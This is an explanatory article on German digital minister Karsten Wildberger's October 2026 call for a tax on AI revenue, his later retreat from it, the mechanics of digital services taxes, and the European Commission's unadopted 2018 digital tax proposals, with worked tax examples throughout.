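# Wildberger's AI revenue tax proposal and the German and European digital levies before it

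## How digital taxes on revenue work

On 13 October 2026, Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, called for a tax on the revenue that artificial intelligence earns in Germany, with the proceeds to pay for retraining workers, as Cornelißen reported in *Wildberger und die KI-Steuer* (2026). Germany has no such tax, but several other countries already tax the revenue of large internet companies through a digital services tax. *Digital Service Taxes* (EU Tax Observatory, 2023) defines this as a tax on a multinational company's gross revenue from specific digital activities provided to users in a country. Gross revenue is everything customers pay, while ordinary corporate tax applies only to profit, which is what remains after costs. Governments turned to taxing revenue because an old rule about where companies pay tax on their profits prevents them from taxing the profits of many online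 sellers.

### Why a foreign company can owe little German profit tax

Countries settle by treaty which of them may tax a company that operates across a border. Since 1928 these treaties have let a country tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a permanent establishment there. This is usually an office, a branch or another fixed place of business, and in some cases an agent who acts for the company. In the International Monetary Fund working paper *Taxing Cross-Border Services*, Hebous, Crowley and colleagues (2026) point out that physical presence was once a plausible sign that a company took a real part in a country's market. Today a company can sell advertising, software, streaming or cloud computing (computing power and storage rented over the internet) throughout a country without any physical presence there.

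Suppose a software company in California sells subscriptions worth €100 million a year to customers in Germany through its website. Its staff and servers are elsewhere. It has no permanent establishment in Germany, so it owes no German tax on its profit from these sales. A competitor in Munich with the same sales pays German tax on its profit. The complaint is that Germany, where the customers are, gets no share of the tax on the Californian company's profit, although the company may well pay tax at home.

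Many large companies have a German subsidiary whose profit Germany taxes, but that profit can be small. If the subsidiary takes in €100 million, pays €85 million to a sister company in a low-tax country for the use of software and a brand, and spends €12 million on its own staff and offices, only €3 million remains for Germany to tax. The subsidiary is supposed to pay its sister company the price that two unrelated companies would agree on (the "arm's-length" price), but for software that only one group owns, there is often no comparable sale to check against. Such payments are common. Hebous and colleagues report that trade between related companies made up 49% of US imports of digitally deliverable services in 2023.

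India, Nigeria and a handful of other countries have written laws that count large online sales alone as a taxable presence. These laws conflict with existing tax treaties, most of which still require a physical presence. Tax offices must also work out how much profit to tax, and the usual method assigns profit to the places where a company has people, assets and risks. A digital presence with none of these is assigned little or no profit. A tax on revenue avoids the need to assign profit, and governments design it to fall outside income tax treaties.

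### Why VAT does not settle the complaint

Germany charges value-added tax (VAT) on digital services at the standard rate of 19%, even when the seller is abroad. A consumer pays €119 for a €100 subscription, and the foreign seller registers with the tax authorities and passes on the €19. Under a rule called the reverse charge, a business customer pays the foreign seller only €100, reports the €19 to the tax office itself, and normally deducts it in the same return. Banks, schools and public bodies often cannot deduct the full amount, because much of what they provide is exempt from VAT, so they bear the tax they cannot deduct.

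In each of these cases, the law intends the customer's side to bear the tax. The seller still has its €100 and the same profit it would have made without VAT. The Munich competitor charges the same 19% and also pays German profit tax. So when a foreign company points to the VAT it sends to Germany, it is pointing to a tax on German consumption that it collects. Hebous and colleagues consider a broad VAT the best available instrument, but they also note that it "does not tax the income of the non-resident supplier".

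### The parts of a digital services tax

The calculation itself is short:

**tax = rate × covered revenue × share assigned to the country**

If a group earns €2 billion a year worldwide from the services the law covers, and the law's rules assign 10% of that to Germany, the German revenue is €200 million and a 3% tax comes to €6 million. France's tax is calculated the same way. The Tax Foundation, a US research group, describes it as the sums received for a covered service, multiplied by a coefficient for France's share, multiplied by 3%.

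Designing a digital revenue tax mostly means defining its terms. The four taxes below, from the comparison by Hebous and colleagues, show how much the definitions can differ.

| Country | Rate | Services covered | Worldwide threshold | Domestic threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2% | Social media, search engines, online marketplaces, and the advertising on them | £500 million | £25 million |
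| Spain | 3% | Online advertising, intermediation, transfer of user data | €750 million | €3 million |
| Türkiye | 5% (2.5% from January 2027) | As in Spain, plus streaming and some cloud computing | €750 million | about €375,400 |
| Nepal | 2% | All digital services, foreign suppliers only | none | about €12,000 |

Nearly all digital taxes on revenue cover online advertising and intermediation, meaning platforms that bring buyers and sellers together. For a platform, the taxable amount is normally its commission. If a guest pays €200 for a holiday flat and the booking site keeps €30, the tax applies to the €30. Legislators have mostly kept the list of taxed services short, because a tax on everything automated or delivered online would be hard to define, would soon be outdated and would hit many services that businesses buy as inputs. The drawbacks of a short list are that companies and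 tax offices argue about whether a service is covered, and that the companies taxed tend to be foreign.

**Size thresholds.** A group usually owes the tax only if its worldwide revenue and its revenue in the country each exceed a threshold. This spares small firms the cost of tracking their users' locations, and it leaves very few taxpayers. In the United Kingdom, 18 groups paid for the tax year 2020–21, and five of them paid about 90% of the total. In most countries the domestic threshold is a trigger, so a group that exceeds it owes tax on all its taxable domestic revenue. With a trigger of €25 million and a 3% rate, a group with €24.9 million of such revenue owes nothing, while one with €25.1 million owes €753,000. The United Kingdom treats its £25 million threshold as an allowance and taxes only the revenue above it, so the tax bill doesn't jump when a group crosses the threshold.

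Digital taxes on revenue range from 2% to 5% in the countries that Hebous and colleagues compare. These rates are lower than typical corporate tax rates, but they apply to revenue, which is usually much larger than the profit that corporate tax applies to.

**Revenue sourcing** rules determine how much revenue counts as earned in a country, which can differ from the country where the money was paid. If a shop in Italy buys advertising from a platform in Ireland and people in Spain see the advertisements, a typical digital services tax assigns the revenue to Spain because the viewers are there. The platform estimates their location from IP addresses, location data or user profiles. Marketplace revenue is assigned by the location of the buyer or the seller, and a delivery address can serve as evidence. The few laws that cover streaming and cloud services generally use the location of the paying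 customer. Where data on individual transactions are missing, some countries accept a formula, such as domestic users divided by worldwide users.

**Who files.** The group that sells the service calculates and pays the tax, usually once a year, and one company can file for the whole group. The main practical difference from a withholding tax is that the customer has no part in it. The customer deducts a withholding tax from the payment and sends it to the tax office, so that tax needs a payer in the country. In the advertising example, Spain has viewers but no payer, so a withholding tax there would normally collect nothing.

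The levy that entered the EU budget talks in November 2026 is a typical digital tax on revenue. According to Rudl's *In welche Richtung die Digitalsteuer gehen kann* (2026), companies with revenue of at least €750 million worldwide and €50 million in the EU would pay 3% of their revenue from online advertising, intermediation and the sale of user data.

How the government spends the money is a separate choice. France, for instance, uses the revenue from its music streaming tax to fund its national music center. Hebous and colleagues class that tax as a different kind of levy, tied to one media sector and its cultural policy, but they do not consider earmarking a meaningful economic difference. Reserving the revenue for retraining, as Wildberger suggested, would not change who ends up paying.

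### Revenue tax against profit tax

The table compares a 3% revenue tax with a 30% profit tax for three companies, each with €100 million of revenue in the country. Companies in Germany pay close to 30% tax on their profits.

| | 10% margin | 50% margin | Loss-making |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | €100m | €100m | €100m |
| Costs | €90m | €50m | €120m |
| Profit before tax | €10m | €50m | –€20m |
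| 3% revenue tax | €3m | €3m | €3m |
| Revenue tax as share of profit | 30% | 6% | no profit to tax |
| 30% profit tax | €3m | €15m | €0 |

A revenue tax takes a share of profit equal to the tax rate divided by the profit margin. A 3% tax therefore takes 6% of profit at a 50% margin, 30% at a 10% margin, and all of it at a 3% margin. A company with €100 million in revenue and a €20 million loss would still owe €3 million, raising its loss to €23 million. A profit tax, by contrast, takes the most from the company with the highest profit.

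A company may owe both taxes. Businesses can generally deduct a digital services tax as an expense when they calculate their taxable profit, but they cannot set it off against the profit tax itself. The company with the 10% margin would then pay €3 million on its revenue and €2.1 million in profit tax, which is 30% of the remaining €7 million. Its total would be €5.1 million, or 51% of its profit. The company with the 50% margin would pay €17.1 million in total, or about 34% of its profit.

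The United Kingdom softens this by giving groups with low or negative margins on the covered services an option that can reduce or eliminate their bill. But this means the tax office has to look at costs again, and much of the appeal of taxing revenue was that it avoided having to calculate profit.

### The case for and the case against

Supporters argue that users help to create the value that digital companies sell. When people in Germany post, read and click on a social network, advertisers pay the network for their attention and data. On this view, Germany has a claim to part of the income even if the platform and the advertiser are both abroad. The argument fits advertising well but is weaker for services that people buy. A paying customer of a foreign software company contributes little more than a customer of a foreign carmaker does, and few people think that buying a car gives the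 buyer's country a right to tax the carmaker's profit.

Profit shifting is an argument for revenue taxes that does not depend on users. Hebous and colleagues cite an estimate that companies route 13–25% of cross-border royalty payments for tax reasons, which cost governments $3.3–8 billion in 2018. Payments between companies in the same group do not reduce a revenue tax. The German subsidiary described above, with its €3 million of profit, would owe about €0.9 million in profit tax at 30%. A 3% tax on its €100 million of sales would raise €3 million, however much it paid its sister company. Christoph Trautvetter of the Netzwerk Steuergerechtigkeit, a German tax-justice group, made this case to Rudl on grounds of fairness, calling the EU levy an important step against the unfair tax advantage of digital corporations. However, the tax charges companies the same rate whether or not they shift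 profits.

Several governments have also defended their taxes as a stopgap until there is an international agreement. The OECD, the organization of mostly rich countries that has led the talks, drew up a plan whose "Amount A" would let the countries where the largest companies have customers tax part of those companies' profits. Amount A has stalled, and it would cover fewer than 100 corporate groups and less than 2% of global profits.

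One main objection is that the tax ignores costs, so it weighs most on companies with thin margins and on young companies that are still making losses, although high thresholds exempt most of the young ones. Another is that the tax can build up along a supply chain. If an online shop buys advertising from one taxed platform and sells through another, and both raise their fees to cover the tax, the shop pays for it twice. The shop could deduct VAT paid on those fees, but it cannot deduct a digital services tax passed on through them.

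A stronger objection is that the foreign company may not bear the tax at all. Whether it does depends on its costs. A platform facing a 3% tax keeps 97% of its revenue. If serving one more customer costs it next to nothing, the price that brought in the most revenue before the tax still does so afterwards, so the platform has no reason to change its prices and its owners bear the tax. If each extra customer does cost something, the tax affects pricing like a rise of about 3.1% in that cost (1 ÷ 0.97), and part of it is likely to reach customers. Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry's association, argued during an earlier German debate that any surcharge on digital services leads directly or indirectly to higher prices for companies, public authorities and consumers, which is too broad as a general rule.

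Hebous and colleagues cite a theoretical result of this kind for advertising platforms, but warn that it may not hold once platforms compete. For example, a platform taxed on advertising can shift its business toward the untaxed side of the market. The evidence so far, including prices in France and Austria, suggests that customers pay part of the tax. To that extent, a digital services tax works like a second, narrower VAT that business customers cannot deduct, and the foreign company's profit goes untaxed in the customers' country much as before.

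## What Wildberger proposed in October 2026 and what became of it

Karsten Wildberger ran the electronics retailer Ceconomy before he became Germany's first federal digital minister in May 2025. He belongs to the conservative CDU, which governs with its Bavarian sister party, the CSU, and the center-left SPD. He raised the idea of taxing AI in an interview that the Berlin newspaper Tagesspiegel published on 13 October 2026.

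### The interview

Frischholz reports in *Umbau des Arbeitsmarktes finanzieren* that Wildberger expected AI to bring growth and, in the long run, more jobs. He also expected occupations to change and workers to need retraining, and he thought the companies that profit from AI should help pay for it. "We have to tax the extremely high revenue from this technology," he said, adding that the money could finance the rebuilding of the labor market. According to the news agency dpa-AFX, he had in mind retraining and new work in fields such as the skilled trades and care. Cornelißen also quotes him as saying in the interview that "if growth and value are created here, taxes must be paid here too."

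Wildberger was referring to Microsoft founder Bill Gates, who has long called for a tax on robots and AI. heise online's *Digitalminister Wildberger will KI-Umsätze in Deutschland besteuern* (2026) also notes the similarity. According to Frischholz, Gates wants to weaken the incentive to replace people with machines. Wildberger instead wants companies to use more AI, and wants to use the tax proceeds to pay for the consequences. A tax that deters AI use raises less money the better it works, while Wildberger's plan needs AI revenue to keep growing.

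Wildberger had been warning about job losses for some time. osna.fm's *Germany’s Digital Minister Warns of AI‑Driven Job Losses* summarizes an earlier interview with the Neue Osnabrücker Zeitung in which he said that the era of industry as a "job-making machine" was ending. He said that programmers, mathematicians and many others who lost their jobs to AI would need new, meaningful work, and he asked employers, unions and civil society to plan for this together. He also said that rejecting AI would be the worst reaction.

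Research by DIW, an economic research institute in Berlin, gives some support to his choice of examples. DIW found that AI could change software development more than any other group of occupations, followed by groups such as accounting and banking, and that within an occupation, simpler jobs are more exposed than complex ones. The research measures how much AI could transform the work, not how many jobs would be lost, so it does not show how many people would need retraining or what that would cost.

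### The retreat

Wildberger began to back away within hours, telling the television channels RTL and ntv, "I want growth through AI and am not talking about new taxes." *Wildberger setzt auf KI-Wachstum statt zusätzlicher KI-Steuer* (2026) took this to mean no AI tax for the time being, and Cornelißen notes that Wildberger did not rule one out for later. At the Arbeitgebertag, the annual conference of the German employers' associations, he went further, saying, "We have enough taxes." He called the debate about his interview a "schwierige Verkürzung", roughly an unhelpful oversimplification.

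That defense is only partly convincing. Reports did focus on one sentence of a longer interview, but in that sentence Wildberger plainly called for taxing revenue and named a use for the money. German politicians also usually approve the wording of newspaper interviews before publication, so a slip of the tongue is less likely.

Six weeks later he settled on a position between the two. On 24 November, according to *Wildberger bremst Debatte um KI-Abgabe* (2026), he described an AI tax as a long-term option at most and said that AI must first come into use. In an interview with the news agency dpa on 1 December, published in Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Digitalminister im Interview*, he said Germany should first use AI to generate growth, then use that growth to help people through the changes where necessary. He considered growth rates above 4 or 5% "totally realistic", provided that German companies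 and public bodies adopt AI much faster than now. He also thought it too early to discuss an unconditional basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of need.

Wildberger's later position resembles what he had said before October. Particle.news' *Germany’s Digital Minister Warns of Major AI Job Losses* summarizes his earlier argument that leading-edge use of AI would produce outsized growth, which would bring in the higher tax receipts needed to rebuild the employment system. His call for a separate tax on AI revenue therefore departs from an otherwise fairly consistent position, although he has never completely withdrawn the idea.

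A rough calculation shows why a minister might prefer growth to a new tax. Germany's economy produces about €4.5 trillion a year, and taxes and social security contributions take a little under 40% of that. If AI made the economy 1% larger, the state would collect around €17 billion more each year. To raise the same amount, a 3% tax would have to cover about €570 billion of AI revenue, equal to an eighth of the economy's output.

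The weakness of this plan is its timing. In the December interview, Wildberger said that employers in some industries were already more reluctant to hire because machines do certain tasks better. He called young people's entry into the labor market the greatest social challenge of the AI era and a task for a generation. If companies cut back on hiring now and the growth takes years, people will need help before the money is there. A tax on AI revenue could bring in money earlier, since it doesn't depend on the wider economy growing or on AI companies making a profit.

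### What he left open

Wildberger did not specify a rate, tax base or timetable. Without knowing the tax base, nobody can say which companies would pay, how much the tax would raise or how many people's retraining it could fund. Defining AI revenue is one of the hardest parts of designing such a tax, and news reports differed on what Wildberger's would cover. Deutschlandfunk's *Digitalminister Wildberger will KI-Umsätze in Deutschland besteuern* (2026) referred to revenue generated with AI, while Frischholz wrote of the revenue of AI companies. An insurer that uses AI to settle claims is not an AI company, but it would arguably have revenue generated with AI.

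It is also uncertain whether he wanted a new tax at all. His two sentences in the Tagesspiegel point in different directions.

Wildberger was proposing a new tax, if his sentence about "extremely high revenue" is taken literally. He spoke of revenue, whereas existing German taxes on companies' income apply to profit. He tied the money to a purpose, which governments do more often with a new levy than with ordinary tax receipts. He also took up Gates's proposal for a separate tax. The German wording leaves a little doubt, because VAT's legal name in Germany is *Umsatzsteuer*, literally "revenue tax". But VAT is a charge on customers, and Wildberger wanted the companies that profit from AI to contribute.

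The sentence about growth and value created in Germany could also mean, more modestly, that foreign AI providers should pay ordinary tax in the countries where they sell. Cornelißen reads it this way and considers it an old question about taxing large platforms that has little to do with AI. This reading fits Wildberger's statement that he was not talking about new taxes and his older argument that growth would increase tax receipts.

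The two versions would produce very different bills. Suppose an AI company without an office in Germany sells subscriptions worth €200 million a year there:

| | Company makes a loss | Company makes a 20% profit on its German sales |
|---|---|---|
| German profit tax under today's rules | €0 | €0 |
| 30% profit tax, if Germany gained the right to tax these sales | €0 | €12 million |
| New 3% tax on revenue | €6 million | €6 million |

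AI companies that spend heavily on computing power and research can have high revenue and no profit. So if the aim is to draw on high revenue, as Wildberger put it, an ordinary profit tax could miss some of the companies he had in mind.

The modest version would also be hard to carry out. Because of the permanent establishment rule, Germany cannot tax these profits simply by enforcing its existing law more strictly. It would have to renegotiate tax treaties, wait for an international agreement or introduce a different kind of tax. A demand for ordinary taxation could therefore lead to the new tax that Wildberger said he was not talking about.

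### Who would write the law

In the German government, the finance ministry drafts tax law, so Wildberger, as digital minister, could argue for a tax in the cabinet but could not start the process himself. The finance ministry would have to prepare a bill and bring it to the cabinet. The Bundestag, the federal parliament, would then vote on it after its finance committee had examined it. If the states or municipalities received part of the money, the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, would also have to agree.

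He would not control the spending either. The labor ministry is responsible for the law on publicly funded retraining, and the Federal Employment Agency pays for much of the retraining. Since the coalition took office in May 2025, the SPD has led both the finance ministry, which would draft the tax, and the labor ministry, which would run the retraining program.

The SPD's parliamentary group had already considered an excess-profits tax on AI companies at a meeting in early September 2026, though the paper it adopted was much more general. An excess-profits tax applies only to profit above a level that the law treats as normal, so loss-making companies with high revenue would not pay it, but they would pay a revenue tax.

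Wildberger's complaint about where companies pay tax also overlaps with one from the opposition Greens, who had put forward a motion in the Bundestag for a digital tax. The finance committee reported on the motion in June 2026. According to Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Finanzausschusses* (2026), the Greens argue in the motion that Amazon, Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are among the most profitable companies in the world but pay only single-digit tax rates in Germany.

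Before the interview, the coalition's leaders had agreed on one much narrower AI-related tax change. German municipalities levy a trade tax on business profits. When a company has several sites, the law divides the taxable amount among the municipalities according to the wages paid at each one. Suppose a company pays €50 million in wages, of which €500,000 goes to staff at a data center. The town with the data center then receives 1% of the taxable amount, however much the building and its computers cost. Since July 2026 the coalition has wanted to give such towns a larger share. As Cornelißen points out, this would redistribute the money among municipalities without changing how much companies pay, so it would not fund retraining.

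### The reactions

Business associations objected mainly that the tax would fall on the companies that use AI. Birgit Janik of bevh, the German association of online and mail-order retailers, said it would make progress and productivity more expensive, as *KI-Steuer würde Fortschritt und Produktivität verteuern* (2026) reports. The association's members mostly buy AI services, so they would pay more if providers raised their prices to cover the tax.

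Other associations had made similar arguments before Wildberger spoke. eco (2026), the association of the German internet industry, rejected the SPD group's ideas on the day of its September meeting. Its chair, Oliver Süme, said that Germany had set ambitious targets for the use of AI and that policy should not obstruct them with "additional costs and bureaucratic hurdles". Bitkom warned during the debate over a digital levy in November 2025 that higher prices would slow the digitalization of companies and public administration. It also complained that nobody had defined the tax base, a complaint that also applies to Wildberger's proposal.

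These associations represent companies that would pay the tax or buy from those that do. Customers would probably bear part of it, as they have with digital services taxes, but a price increase of a few percent may not stop many companies from using AI. If a €30 monthly subscription saves an employee several hours of work, a company is unlikely to cancel it over a €1 increase. The increase would matter more to companies that buy AI in large volumes and earn little on each sale.

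The experts interviewed in Kipper's *Experten zerlegen Vorstoß zur KI-Steuer* (2026) objected more broadly, warning that an AI tax would miss the cause of the crisis, threaten Germany's mid-sized companies and stifle the country's competitiveness. Kipper had asked where the money for social insurance would come from if algorithms took over more and more work, and one verdict was that the tax would not save the welfare state. That is probably right, but Wildberger had suggested the smaller goal of funding retraining, and a tax could help with that even if it raised far too little to support pensions and health insurance. The danger to mid-sized companies depends on the tax's design. A high revenue threshold would exempt most of them from the tax but would not protect them from higher prices.

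The economist Marcel Fratzscher was more concerned with controlling AI than with taxing it. In ntv's *Wildberger fordert Steuer auf KI-Umsätze* (2026), he called for more state control and warned of a "threat to our existence". A revenue tax would do little to address that concern, because a company could pay it and keep developing the same systems.

Cornelißen thought Wildberger had asked the right question, but he disagreed with the tax as an answer. In his view, it would tax the tool, when the problem is that people may lose their jobs faster than they can find new ones. It would also hit European AI companies such as Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which Wildberger had praised in the same interview. A high revenue threshold could spare smaller European companies, but it would make the tax fall more heavily on American ones.

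His own starting point is how Germany finances social insurance. Employers and employees together pay contributions of about 42% of gross wages, up to an earnings ceiling, but pay nothing comparable on what software produces. If a company replaces an employee who earns €4,000 a month with software, it saves the wage and its share of the contributions, which is about €840 a month. The social insurance funds lose both shares, about €1,680. The present system therefore rewards automation.

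Cornelißen proposes an automation levy on a company's combined wages and profits instead of an AI tax. For example, a labor-intensive company might pay €8 million in wages and keep €2 million in profit, while an automated one pays €2 million in wages and keeps €8 million. With contributions at 42% of wages, social insurance receives about €3.4 million from the first company and its staff, but only about €0.8 million from the second. A levy on each company's combined €10 million would treat them alike, but Cornelißen would set a higher rate for companies with high profits relative to their staff costs. Companies could deduct what they spend on retraining employees or moving them to other jobs.

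Small firms would be exempt, based on their revenue or their wages plus profits rather than their number of employees. Under a headcount limit, a law firm that used AI to shrink from 60 people to 20 could escape the levy. Cornelißen also rejects charging companies only when they cut staff, because the charge would run out after a few years, once the smaller workforce counted as normal, and a start-up that had never employed many people would not pay at all. He concedes that large companies would pay for job losses that others had caused.

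His levy does not require a definition of AI revenue, but it would be hard to apply to the foreign companies Wildberger complained about. When a German law firm replaces clerks with software, Cornelißen expects part of the value to move to software companies, AI developers and data centers, which would then pay the levy. If those companies are in California or Ireland, their wages and profits are there too. He suggests measuring profits for the whole corporate group to prevent avoidance, but Germany would still need the right to charge a foreign group on profits it earns without a taxable presence in the country.

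## The European Commission's 2018 digital tax proposals

On 21 March 2018 the European Commission proposed two ways to tax digital companies in the countries where their users are. One was a digital services tax on revenue. The other would have changed the permanent establishment rule so that member states could tax the profits of some companies with no office in their territory. EU governments adopted neither, but Rudl writes in *In welche Richtung die Digitalsteuer gehen kann* that the levy under discussion in the EU budget talks of November 2026 roughly follows the proposed revenue tax.

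In September 2017, Germany signed a statement with France, Italy and Spain calling for an "equalisation tax" on the turnover of digital companies in Europe. The European Commission supported the case for such a tax by reporting in *Fair Taxation for the Digital Economy* (2018) that companies with digital business models faced an average effective tax rate of 9.5%, against 23.2% for traditional ones. Those rates were calculated for hypothetical companies, not taken from real tax bills, and part of the gap reflects government tax breaks for research and software.

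The Commission wanted new rules for taxing profit in the long run and meant the revenue tax only as a stopgap. Of the 21 national tax authorities that answered its survey, 14 thought a digital version of permanent establishment was the best lasting solution, and 10 chose a tax on digital revenue as the best temporary one.

### What the revenue tax covered

The European Commission's *Council Directive on the common system of a digital services tax* (2018) would have set a 3% tax on revenue from three services: advertising aimed at the users of a website or app, platforms where users find and deal with each other, and the sale of data about what users do online. The Commission picked these because, in its view, they could not exist in their current form without their users' participation. It left out services whose value comes mainly from the company's own work:

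| Taxed | Not taxed |
|---|---|
| Advertising on a video-sharing site | Subscriptions to a film streaming service |
| A marketplace's commission on other sellers' goods | A shop's online sales of its own goods |
| Membership fees of a dating site | Messaging, e-mail and payment services |
| Sale of data on users' clicks | Sale of data from sensors, or a company's own use of its data |

The widest exclusion was for digital content that a company supplies itself. The Commission's definition of content included music, films, games, computer programs and apps. The inclusion of programs and apps affects whether a list like this could cover AI services. A video game was excluded even if players could compete with each other, because people mainly pay for the game. A site where users upload videos for other users counted as a platform.

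Many companies do both taxed and untaxed business and would have had to separate the two. If an online retailer earned €900 million in the EU from selling its own goods and €100 million in commissions from other sellers, it would have owed 3% of the €100 million. Tax offices would have looked at who bore the risk of unsold stock and who set the price to tell a retailer from a platform.

To prevent double taxation, the company that placed an advertisement would owe the tax rather than the owner of the website where it appeared. If an advertising network sold €100 of space on a newspaper's website and passed €70 to the newspaper, the network would owe €3 on the full €100. It would therefore pay a tenth of the €30 it kept.

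The Commission had also considered taxing all digital services. Its *Impact Assessment* (2018) estimated that cloud services would add about €0.9 billion a year and digital media about €0.4 billion. It advised against the broader tax because these companies also depend heavily on other inputs, such as film production or local staff, so the number of users would be a poor guide to where they create value.

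### Rate, thresholds and expected revenue

The officials advised against a rate above 3% because of its effect on companies with low profits. Among 21 large digital companies, they found a median profit of about €15 per €100 of revenue. A 3% tax would take a fifth of that profit before any deduction from corporate tax.

A corporate group would have owed the tax only if it had more than €750 million in worldwide revenue and more than €50 million in covered revenue in the EU. The first threshold counted revenue of every kind, so a carmaker with billions in sales and €60 million in EU revenue from an online marketplace for used cars would have owed €1.8 million. An advertising company with €700 million in revenue, all of it from covered services in the EU, would have owed nothing.

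The Commission defended the high worldwide threshold as a simple test that spared young companies. Using data on companies of all kinds, it estimated that lowering the threshold to €500 million would raise only about 7% more revenue but more than double the number of taxpayers. It also warned that an EU threshold above €50 million might exclude so many European companies that the tax would in effect discriminate against foreign ones.

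The Commission expected the tax to raise €5 billion a year, as EY (2018) reported. If member states had shared this in proportion to the size of their economies, Germany would have received about €1 billion. The impact assessment shows how uncertain the total was, because its two methods gave very different results for a 3% tax:

| Method | Advertising | Platforms and marketplaces | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
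| Forecasts of revenue in each market for 2019 | €0.8bn | €3.9bn | €4.7bn |
| Accounts and web traffic of 112 large companies | €1.1bn | €0.5bn | €1.6bn |

The second method misses smaller taxpayers and sorts each company by its main business, so it leaves out a marketplace owned by a retailer. The true figure was probably higher than €1.6 billion, but nobody could say by how much. Even €4.7 billion was only about 1% of what EU countries collected in corporate tax. The officials called the revenue potential limited and thought the main benefit was stopping the spread of differing national taxes.

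In *Five Questions about the Digital Services Tax to Pierre Moscovici*, Bauer objected that the Commission had no evidence that taxing digital business models differently would serve member states' economic and fiscal interests. The Commission's impact assessment does contain some evidence, including research on how revenue taxes can limit tax avoidance, but little on who would bear this tax. The officials conceded that there was little evidence on whether companies would pass on a new turnover tax, so they relied on VAT research, which found that on average about a third of a change in the rate reaches consumer prices.

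### How the draft divided revenue among countries

The Commission proposed dividing advertising revenue among countries by how often advertisements appeared on devices in each one, regardless of where payment was made. If a platform had €1 billion of covered advertising revenue in the EU and 18% of the views were in Germany, €180 million would count as German revenue, and the 3% tax on it would be €5.4 million. Companies would locate each device by its IP address, the number that identifies it on the internet, or by a more accurate method if they had one.

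Views outside the EU also counted in the division, although no EU country taxed the revenue assigned to them. The platform in the example might have €4 billion of advertising revenue worldwide and a quarter of its views in the EU, so €1 billion would be assigned to the EU.

The rule treated every view as equally valuable, but advertisers pay more to reach people in some countries than in others. Suppose a view in Germany costs twice as much as one elsewhere in the EU. Advertisements seen in Germany would bring in about €305 million of the €1 billion, and 3% of that is €9.2 million. Because the rule counted only views, Germany would collect €5.4 million of this tax, and other countries would collect the rest. In a later version of the text, governments divided the revenue from each transaction separately. That would largely solve the problem when advertisers buy campaigns for one country at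 a time.

For marketplaces, the Commission counted the users in each country who had completed a transaction, whether as buyers or sellers. When a guest in Germany books a flat from a host in Spain and the host pays the platform a €100 fee, half of the fee counts as German revenue and each country collects €1.50. The Commission reasoned that a marketplace needs both buyers and sellers, and that platforms often let one side in free to attract the other. Because the draft counted users rather than transactions, a person who bought once a year counted as much as one who bought every week.

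Platforms without transactions, such as dating sites, would have divided their revenue among countries in proportion to the number of account holders, counting each person in the country where they had opened the account. Someone who joined in Germany and later moved to Portugal would still have counted for Germany. For revenue from data sales, companies would have used the number of people in each country whose data they had sold.

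The European Commission acknowledged in its impact assessment that assigning revenue to the country where the payment came from would have been simpler. It rejected the idea because the tax was based on the argument that users create value, and the users of an advertising platform usually pay nothing. To limit paperwork, it proposed letting a company file a single return in one member state, which would pass on the other countries' shares of the tax.

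### Profit tax without an office

The second draft, the European Commission's *Rules relating to the corporate taxation of a significant digital presence* (2018), would have kept the tax on profit and extended the meaning of permanent establishment. A company would have had a "significant digital presence", and so a taxable one, in any member state where it met one of these conditions within a year:

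- more than €7 million in revenue from digital services to users there
- more than 100,000 users there
- more than 3,000 contracts for digital services with business customers there

The list of services was much longer than for the revenue tax and covered almost anything automated that is supplied over the internet, including software and streaming. The Commission set the €7 million threshold so that the tax involved would justify the cost of complying in another country. It used the same thresholds for every member state, so 100,000 users meant about one person in 800 in Germany but one in five in Malta.

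The tax office would have treated a company's digital presence as a separate business and worked out what profit it would have earned. The usual method assigns almost no profit to a presence without staff, so the Commission wanted to count activities such as collecting users' data or selling advertising space as the work of the digital presence, even if the staff and computers were elsewhere. The company would normally have divided its profit among countries using measures such as research and marketing costs, user numbers and the amount of data collected.

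The draft did not say how much weight each measure should have, although the tax depends heavily on the weights. Suppose a company with €500 million in profit has 10% of its users in Germany but spends nothing on research or marketing there. If user numbers and spending each have a weight of one half, Germany can tax 5% of the profit, or €25 million. At a 30% tax rate, it collects €7.5 million. If user numbers have a weight of only one fifth, it collects €3 million.

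Tax treaties were a bigger obstacle. The draft did not apply to companies from a non-EU country that had a tax treaty with the member state, unless the treaty contained a similar rule. Germany has a tax treaty with the United States, so it could not have taxed the Californian software company described earlier, even though the company's €100 million in German sales far exceeded the threshold. The Commission recommended that member states renegotiate their treaties, but the United States would have had to agree.

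Within the EU, the new rule would have applied even where it conflicted with treaties between member states. Many American companies sell to Europeans through a subsidiary in Ireland, and Germany could have taxed that subsidiary's German profits. But a group could have tried to avoid the rule by selling directly from the United States. The proposed revenue tax did not have this gap because it would have applied to companies from any country. In spring 2018, finance ministers agreed to discuss the revenue tax first.

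### Why governments did not agree

EU tax laws need the consent of every member state's government, while most other EU laws need the support of 55% of member states representing 65% of the population. The Commission classed its revenue tax as an indirect tax and the digital presence rule as part of direct taxation, and the EU treaty requires unanimity for both. The European Parliament has only an advisory vote on tax laws. It approved the revenue tax with amendments by 451 votes to 69, with 64 abstentions, according to Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation.

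Opposition from four countries was enough to stop the proposed tax. A French official told The Irish Times that 23 member states backed the idea and only Ireland, Sweden, Denmark and Finland opposed it in principle. Together, these four had about 5% of the EU's population. The Tax Foundation reports that they considered the tax a departure from sound tax principles and wanted a broader international agreement before the EU acted alone. According to Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, some smaller countries also doubted that the revenue would justify the cost.

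Ireland also had a financial reason to oppose the tax. Google and Facebook ran their European business from Dublin, and the Commission expected member states to let companies deduct the new tax from their taxable profit. If a platform paid €5.4 million to Germany and deducted it in Ireland, where the corporate tax rate was 12.5%, Ireland would lose €675,000. Ireland would have collected little from the new tax itself because its population is small.

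Germany's support weakened during 2018. The Tax Journal (2018) reported that by November France and Germany had scaled back their plans and agreed to wait for the result of the OECD talks, due in 2020. Rudl counts Germany among the countries that long held back a digital tax, partly to avoid angering US President Donald Trump, who regularly threatened tariffs in response. The German government had good reason to worry about its exporters, because in 2018 the Trump administration was considering tariffs on European cars and Germany sold more than €110 billion of goods a year to the United States. A 1% tariff on those goods would have come to about as much as Germany could expect to raise from the digital tax.

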